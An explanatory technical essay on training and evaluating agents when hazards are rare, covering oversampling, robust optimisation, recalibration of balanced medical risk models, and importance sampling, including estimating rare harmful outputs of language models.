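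The guarantee requires more data as the number of unknowns grows. A road might have a hundred bends, each with its own unknown frequency of ice. A simple way to make all hundred bounds hold together with 95 per cent confidence is to set each one at 99.95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 clear trips, the bound for each bend is then 0.0076 instead of 0.003, and the car needs about 3,800 clear trips before it can drive fast anywhere.

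*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) reduces this problem by placing the uncertainty on parameters that several probabilities share. Its policies came with tighter guarantees as data arrived, though the version with the tightest guarantees took the most computation. If all hundred bends share one frequency, each trip supplies a hundred observations, and 15 clear trips bring the bound down to 0.002. This depends on the bends actually sharing a frequency. If one bend were in permanent shade, where ice is ten times as common, the shared bound would be far too low for that bend.

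A trainer who is pessimistic about ice should also be pessimistic about the risk of slowing down. Suppose 1,000 trips have passed without ice, and 1,000 slow approaches have passed without a collision from behind. The upper bound on the probability of each is 0.003. With both bounds applied, driving fast is worth 7 and driving slowly is worth only 8 − 998 × 0.003 = 5, so the pessimistic choice is now to drive fast. If the trainer applied the bound only to ice and assumed that slowing down was perfectly safe, driving slowly would be worth 8 and would look like the better choice.

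### What a little extra caution costs

*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) gives a reason to think that a small amount of extra caution does little harm. It studies decisions that can vary continuously, such as how much stock to order or how to divide money between investments. The adversary, like the one with a temperature, incurs a penalty for shifting the odds away from the data. The penalty shrinks as a parameter δ grows, so δ = 0 means no robustness and a larger δ means more.

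For small δ, and with plenty of data, they prove that

- the average reward falls by an amount proportional to δ²
- the variance of the reward falls by an amount proportional to δ.

Halving δ therefore halves the reduction in variance but quarters the loss in average reward. Average reward peaks at the best decision, and the top of a smooth peak is almost flat, so a small step away loses very little. The variance need not be at its lowest there, so the same step can reduce it a good deal.

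The bend fits this picture if the car can choose any speed *s* from 0 (slow) to 1 (fast), earning 8 + 2*s* on a clear road and 8 − 998*s*² on ice. These formulas match the earlier rewards of 8 for driving slowly on either road, 10 for driving fast on a clear road and −990 for driving fast on ice. If the true frequency of ice is 0.002, the best speed is 0.5. The table shows how the car performs on the real road after training with exact weights for various assumed frequencies.

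| Assumed frequency of ice | Speed the car learns | Average reward on the real road | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (true) | 0.50 | 8.50 | 125 |
| 0.0025 | 0.40 | 8.48 | 51 |
| 0.004 | 0.25 | 8.37 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 8.02 | almost 0 |

Assuming a quarter more ice than there is loses the car 0.02 per trip but cuts the variance by more than half. Assuming fifty times too much loses it 0.48, nearly everything it could gain by going faster than a crawl. The theorem covers the first case. Gotoh and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply to large values of δ, where their experiments suggest that the loss grows quickly and the variance stops falling.

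It also doesn't apply to the original bend with only two speeds, because that case has no smooth peak. Slightly exaggerating the frequency either changes nothing or switches the car from fast to slow, and the loss from switching is proportional to how far the true frequency is below 0.002. Many real decisions are like this, such as whether to overtake or whether to answer a request.

Gotoh and colleagues tested their method on real investment data with 50 months of returns for ten industries, which is very little for estimating how ten investments move together. At δ = 3, their estimate of the variance fell by 42 per cent and the expected utility, their measure of reward, fell by 0.07 per cent. In a second test, predicting breast cancer diagnoses, a small δ raised the average score by about 1 per cent. They explain that decisions fitted to limited data scatter around the best one, and robustness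 can sometimes reduce the resulting loss. The gain is small and disappears as the amount of data grows.

In the same investment test, the usual confidence levels of 90, 95 and 99 per cent corresponded to δ values of 55, 58 and 63, far above the range of 2 to 5 that Gotoh and colleagues judged reasonable. On three later periods of market data, the portfolios chosen at those levels had low variance but gave up a substantial amount of utility. A confidence level describes the data and does not account for how much caution reduces performance on a particular task.

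They recommend a different way to choose δ. The trainer draws many new data sets at random from the original one, finds the robust decision for each at several values of δ, and scores those decisions on the original data. The trainer then plots the average reward against the variance to see where further robustness lowers the reward too much to justify the reduction in variance.

That method fails when the hazard is missing from the data. Every sample drawn from 1,000 clear trips is also clear, and the adversary can only change the probabilities of outcomes that have already occurred. With no ice in the record, the method would assign no benefit to caution. A trainer facing a hazard that rare needs a bound from outside the sample, such as the one based on the length of the clear record or one based on weather statistics.

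### Hazards that respond to the agent

Some hazards have no fixed frequency to estimate because another person decides when they happen. Suppose someone pours water on the bend on freezing nights to make cars crash, but only when cars take the bend fast. While the car drives slowly, the record stays clear and the upper bound on the hazard's frequency falls. Once the bound drops below 0.002, the trainer lets the car speed up, and the person starts pouring water again. The calculation behind the bound assumes that the frequency stays the same across trips, but here it depends on the car's own policy.

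When an attacker may ice the road, correcting to a past frequency is a mistake in principle, however accurate the records. The relevant figure is how often the attacker *could* ice it. If that is one night in ten, training at 0.1 without likelihood-ratio weights is reasonable, because driving fast would be worth −90 once the attacker noticed the agent doing so.

Caution isn't always the right response to an attacker, though, because an attacker can exploit it too. Suppose the attacker can either ice the bend, which makes a fast car crash, or follow the car closely enough to hit it if it slows, but can't do both on the same trip. If the car always drives at the same speed, the attacker can choose the matching hazard, and the car earns −990 on every trip the attacker targets. If the car picks its speed at random with roughly even odds, and the attacker has to choose a hazard first, the car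 avoids about half of these crashes and averages about −490.

Whether randomness helps depends on what the attacker can see. Grand-Clément connects robust planning with two kinds of game, one where the opponent sees the agent's move before moving and one where both move at once. An attacker who could see the car's speed before choosing would defeat the random policy too. Training against a fixed frequency of ice, with or without the correction, does not prepare the car for either game.

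### A chosen bound and an accidental one

A defender of uncorrected oversampling could object that an upper bound is just another inflated frequency. Both make the car act as if ice were more common than the best estimate, and the 95 per cent level is a convention.

The bound, unlike *q*, was chosen for a reason that others can check. It is calculated from a trip record and a confidence level, it falls as the record grows, and a colleague who thinks 95 per cent too strict can recalculate it at 80. If hazards really occurred on a tenth of trips, the chance of 1,000 clear trips would be about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Nobody would choose a confidence level that strict, and the trainer picked *q* = 0.1 only to supply practice.

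Gotoh and colleagues describe another option, which doesn't require choosing a confidence level. The trainer sets an acceptable reward and picks the decision that still achieves it under the largest errors in the assumed odds. If the car has to average a reward of at least 7 per trip on the bend, driving fast meets the target if ice occurs on at most three trips in a thousand, and driving slowly meets it if the car behind hits it on at most one trip in a thousand. A car that slows gently may stay well below the second limit, but one that brakes as hard as Cruise's cars did, with about 1.3 crashes per thousand hard stops, would not.

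## Risk estimates taken from an agent trained on oversampled hazards

People and programs act on a trained agent's risk estimates. A monitor may sound an alarm or hand control to a human when the estimated chance of a crash passes some limit, and a company may use the estimated failure rate to decide whether to deploy the agent. An agent trained at *q* can choose the right actions and still give estimates that are badly wrong at *p*.

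Suppose that, in the earlier version of the icy bend where frost on the verge is a clue to ice, the car hands over to a human whenever the chance of ice exceeds 1 per cent. Without frost, that chance is 1.1 per cent in the simulator, so a car relying on the simulator's figures hands over on every trip. On the real road the chance without frost is 0.01 per cent, so the car should hand over only when it sees frost, which happens on about one trip in 92.

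### Repairing a single prediction

Oversampling multiplies the odds of ice by the same factor whatever the car has observed, so one division undoes it:

true odds = reported odds × [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [*q*/(1 − *q*)].

With *p* at 0.001 and *q* at 0.1, the multiplier is 1/111, the inverse of the factor *k* worked out earlier. A reported 50 per cent means odds of 1 to 1, so the true odds are 1 to 111 and the true probability is about 0.9 per cent. A reported 91 per cent, the simulator's figure for a frosty trip, becomes the true figure of 8.3 per cent. The correction keeps the predictions in the same order, so an engineer could instead leave them uncorrected and change the handover limit. A limit of 1 per cent on the real road corresponds to 53 per cent in the simulator's figures.

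The corrected estimate depends on *p* as much as a likelihood-ratio weight does. If the true frequency is 0.003 rather than 0.001, the same reported 50 per cent is corrected to 2.6 per cent.

Social scientists have used this correction for decades. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) studied 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. They showed that a researcher can collect every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, saving up to 99 per cent of the variable cost of data collection. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which models the log odds of war as a weighted sum of the predictors, and subtracts a constant from the log odds. For the bend the constant is ln 111, or 4.7. Weighting each record by its likelihood ratio also works. King and Zeng note that weighting works better if the model has the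 wrong form and the sample is large, while subtracting the constant is slightly more precise if the form is right.

They also found that a model fitted at the natural frequency tends to underestimate the chance of a rare event, because the few events in the sample seldom include the less typical ones. Their rough formula for a simple case implies that, if ice has a probability of 0.001 per trip, a model fitted to 10,000 trips would understate the odds by about 5 per cent, and one fitted to 2,000 trips by about 22 per cent. The formula gives no bias when events make up half the sample, which is a further reason to oversample and then correct the estimates.

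### What balancing does to medical predictions

When a disease is rare, many medical researchers balance the training set so that half the patients have it. They duplicate rare cases, discard common ones, or use SMOTE, which creates new rare cases by interpolating between real ones.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated patients whose true risks they knew, so they could measure what balancing did. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount an analyst must add to the predicted log odds to make them right on average. Without balancing, it was between −0.05 and 0.03. The table compares the results after balancing with the shift that the change in base rate should produce by itself.

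| True share of patients with the outcome | Median intercept after balancing | Shift expected from the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.5 or lower | −4.6 |
| 10% | −2.1 or lower | −2.2 |
| 30% | −0.7 or lower | −0.8 |

An intercept of −4.5 means that the predicted odds are 90 times too high. Balancing did not improve how well the models ranked patients by risk. When the researchers refitted only the constant on the original data, the intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03 in nearly every scenario, so the wrong base rate accounted for almost all of the error.

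They then built models to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant, using data from 3,369 patients, a fifth of whom had cancer. The balanced models caught more cancers at the usual cut-off of 50 per cent, but a model trained on the original data did about as well with a lower cut-off. A doctor who used the balanced models' risk estimates without adjusting them would have referred too many women for specialist surgery. At cut-offs of 30 per cent or more, the unnecessary referrals outweighed the useful ones, so referring nobody would have been better.

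The same pattern appears in real clinical data. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. When the training data were balanced, the models' scores for ranking patients changed by 0.01 or less, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Balancing raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, by 0.029 to 0.080. This is a large increase. In one dataset, 4 per cent of people had undiagnosed diabetes, and a model that gave everyone a risk of 4 per cent would have had a Brier score of only 0.038.

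Giving a rare class extra weight in the training objective has the same effect as oversampling it. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a model trained with a weight of 124/125 on people who died by suicide and 1/125 on everyone else. If the weights took full effect, the model would estimate a 50 per cent risk for a person whose true risk was 0.8 per cent.

Researchers who test balancing methods rarely check how well the predicted probabilities match the outcomes. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) examined 71 empirical studies of such methods and found that none reported this.

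### When the repair fails

Dividing the odds is exact only if the simulator changed how often the hazard occurs and nothing else. Icy trips must look the same in the simulator as on the road, and so must trips without ice. Suppose every icy trip in the simulator has frost, but one in ten icy trips on the real road has none. The car would then learn that the chance of ice on a trip without frost is zero. The true figure is about 1 in 10,000, and multiplying zero cannot correct the estimate. Adversarial training breaks the condition more thoroughly, because the adversary picks the most damaging version of each hazard and keeps changing its choice, so there is no single *q* to divide by.

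The formula also fails with SMOTE, because the synthetic cases don't follow the distribution of the real ones. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found that the formula worked for models trained on data with common cases removed but not for those trained with SMOTE.

A model may also not fully learn the altered frequency. Liu tested groups of decision trees on five datasets, one of which had 70 common cases for every rare one. After SMOTE balanced that dataset, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies rose only from 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. The gap would have been much larger if the model had fully learned the new base rate. Large tree models can fit almost every training case individually, so the mix of cases probably affects them less, much as weights lost their effect on Byrd and Lipton's neural networks. Dividing the odds by 70 to correct for the balancing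 would then make most of the predictions far too low, and a driving agent that relied on them would fail to raise alarms when it should.

A trainer can guard against this by first checking the predictions on fresh trips from the simulator, where ice is plentiful. If the predicted chance of ice is 50 per cent on a set of trips, about half of them should have ice. Once the predictions are right at *q*, the division makes them right at *p*.

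Liu recommends fitting a correction curve to held-out data at the original frequency. This cut the average gap for SMOTE models from 6.1 to 2.1 points, compared with 5.2 for models trained without balancing. However, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always repair the damage. Fitting the curve also requires a fair number of real hazards, and the trainer may not have enough if only one trip in a thousand is icy.

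### Why a value has no such repair

The probability of ice on one bend concerns a single event whose odds changed by a known amount, but a value sums rewards from many events, and the total doesn't show how much came from the hazard. In the simulator, driving fast on the bend has a value of −90, and so does taking a route with an unavoidable toll of 90. On the real road, driving fast has a value of 9, but the toll route still has a value of −90. No formula that uses only the value, *p* and *q* can give the right real-road value for both.

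Simple division also gives the wrong chance of failure over a long trip, even though that chance is a probability. Take a hundred bends, each icy with probability 0.001 on the road and 0.1 in the simulator. The chance of meeting ice at least once is 9.5 per cent on the road and 99.997 per cent in the simulator. Dividing the simulator's odds by 111 gives 99.7 per cent, because the odds changed at every bend and the division corrects for only one change. The correct factor here is about 358,000, and it depends on the number of bends, which can change with the route the car chooses.

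### Training one way and measuring another

An engineer who needs a value or a failure rate can train without correction, then freeze the policy and evaluate it with likelihood-ratio weights. Evaluating a fixed policy in this way was the original use of Frank and colleagues' method.

Suppose the frozen policy drives fast on the bend and the engineer wants to know how often it slides. In 10,000 trips at the true hazard frequency, it slides about 10 times, and the estimate has a typical error of 32 per cent. In 10,000 trips with the hazard oversampled to *q* = 0.1, it slides about 1,000 times, each weighted by 0.01. The estimate is still 0.001 on average, but its typical error is 3 per cent. Sampling at the true frequency would need 111 times as many trips to reach the same error.

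Measuring with likelihood-ratio weights avoids the doubts about neural networks because the weights aren't used in training. The same trips also give the average reward at the true hazard frequency, which can reveal excess caution. A car that learned to drive slowly would score 8, compared with 9 for a fast policy. The engineer would still have to retrain the car or accept the lower reward.

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain why plain testing is impractical for a well-designed system. If the system fails once in a billion runs, estimating its failure rate with a typical error of 10 per cent takes about 10¹¹ runs. They instead train a second agent to control the chance events around the frozen policy, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise. This agent starts with an easy definition of failure, so that some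 fraction of its runs always qualifies, and tightens the definition as it improves. Weighting its failures by their likelihood ratios then gives an estimate of the failure rate.

Corso and colleagues tested their method on a controller that balances a pendulum, where it was more accurate than plain simulation with fewer samples. They warned that earlier tools, which search for the most likely or most dramatic failure, can converge on one kind of failure and miss the others. They therefore trained several proposals at once and weighted each run by the average of all the proposals.

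### Outputs that appear once in a billion texts

A language model writes text by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from probabilities that it computes, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer almost always and a harmful one very rarely. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the harmful answers occur. The hazard here comes from the model's own random choices, not its surroundings, but the weighting is the same.

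Their proposal is a copy of the model with slightly altered internal parameters. They train the copy in rounds:

1. The copy writes a batch of texts.
2. The algorithm adjusts the copy to make the rare event likelier, using a score that rises before the event has ever happened. If the event is the appearance of a certain token, the score is the probability the copy gives that token at each step.
3. A penalty limits how far the copy's probabilities drift from the original model's at every token. The algorithm strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

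After 300 rounds, the researchers freeze the copy, generate new texts with it and weight each text by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. That weight is a product over all the tokens, so it can become extreme, just as the weight for a trip with many bends can. For this reason, the penalty acts at every step.

An estimate of one in a billion is hard to check because the true probability is normally unknown. Yang and colleagues chose most of their events so that they could calculate the true probability. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so they could add up the chance of a given token along ordinary texts without waiting for it to appear. Their 319 events, on two small models (GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2), had probabilities down to 10⁻⁹.

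For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 texts to come within a factor of ten of the truth 95 per cent of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including the computing time spent on training the copy, the average gain on such single-token events stayed above 800-fold at every plotted level of accuracy, for texts of 10, 30 and 50 tokens.

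The gains were smaller for more complicated events. The best gain was 35-fold when three given tokens had to appear in a fixed order, and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. These events were also more common, with probabilities between about one in 150 and one in 800,000, which makes plain sampling more competitive. For the most common ordered sequence, with a probability of 0.0026, the method took about 59 times as much computing as generating texts and counting how often the sequence appeared.

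These results show that weighted estimation can estimate probabilities that are too low for plain testing to measure. But an error of a factor of ten is still large when deciding whether to deploy an agent, and producing a token in a short story is very different from deleting a database. Yang and colleagues say that more realistic tests will need failures whose true probability someone can establish independently.

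### Failures that the proposal never draws

Even if a proposal distribution can produce every failure that the real system can, samples from it will usually miss the failures it makes very unlikely, so the weighted risk estimate will tend to be too low.

Suppose spilled oil, present on two trips in a thousand, also makes a fast car slide on the bend, so that the true chance of a slide is 0.003. The simulator's designers concentrated on ice and let oil appear on only one trip in ten million. A batch of 10,000 simulated trips has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no oil, and the estimate is then about 0.001 with an apparent error of 3 per cent. The method is still unbiased, because roughly one batch in a thousand will contain an oily trip. That trip has a weight of 20,000, which raises the batch's estimate to about 2, an impossible value for a probability. An engineer who runs one batch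 will almost certainly get the low figure, with no sign in the data that anything is missing.

One method tested in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) learned its proposal in stages, with no limit on how narrow the proposal could become. On four of seven test problems, it returned either zero or no finite number in all 20 runs. It failed even on a problem where the event was fairly common, with a true probability of 0.0022, although plain sampling with 100,000 draws produced a usable estimate there every time.

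The learned proposals had collapsed onto a small part of the failure region. When Lorek and colleagues forced each component of the proposal to keep at least half the spread of the original distribution, the estimation failures stopped. They prove that this constraint keeps the variance of the estimate finite, but add that the variance can still be large and the proposal may still miss a whole region of failures.

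The usual diagnostics can't show whether the proposal missed some failures, because they use only the samples it drew. Yang and colleagues adjust their penalty according to how evenly the weights are spread, but they state that an even spread does not guarantee that the copy covers failures it never produced.

A partial safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the true distribution, which statisticians call defensive sampling. If a tenth of the trips on the bend come from the true odds, no weight can exceed 10. About 1,000 of 10,000 trips then have oil at its real frequency, and the chance of seeing at least one oily trip rises from 0.1 to 86 per cent. The safeguard reduces precision somewhat. In a test by Lorek and colleagues, a defensive method never returned zero, but its variance was about 17 times that of a similar method that instead limited how narrow the proposal could be.

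Defensive sampling protects only against failures common enough to turn up in the plain trips. A thousand plain trips without an unexpected failure put an upper limit of about three in a thousand on the chance of one per trip, by the same reasoning as for clear trips in a road record. An engineer could therefore report a weighted estimate for the failures the proposal was built to find, which may be one in a billion, and the limit from the plain trips for everything else.

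This makes a weighted estimate better evidence against deployment than for it. A high estimate comes with recorded failures that engineers can replay and examine, while a low one may mean only that the search was too narrow. If the simulator contains no oil, engineers can't detect the problem from either figure and have to rely on records from real roads.
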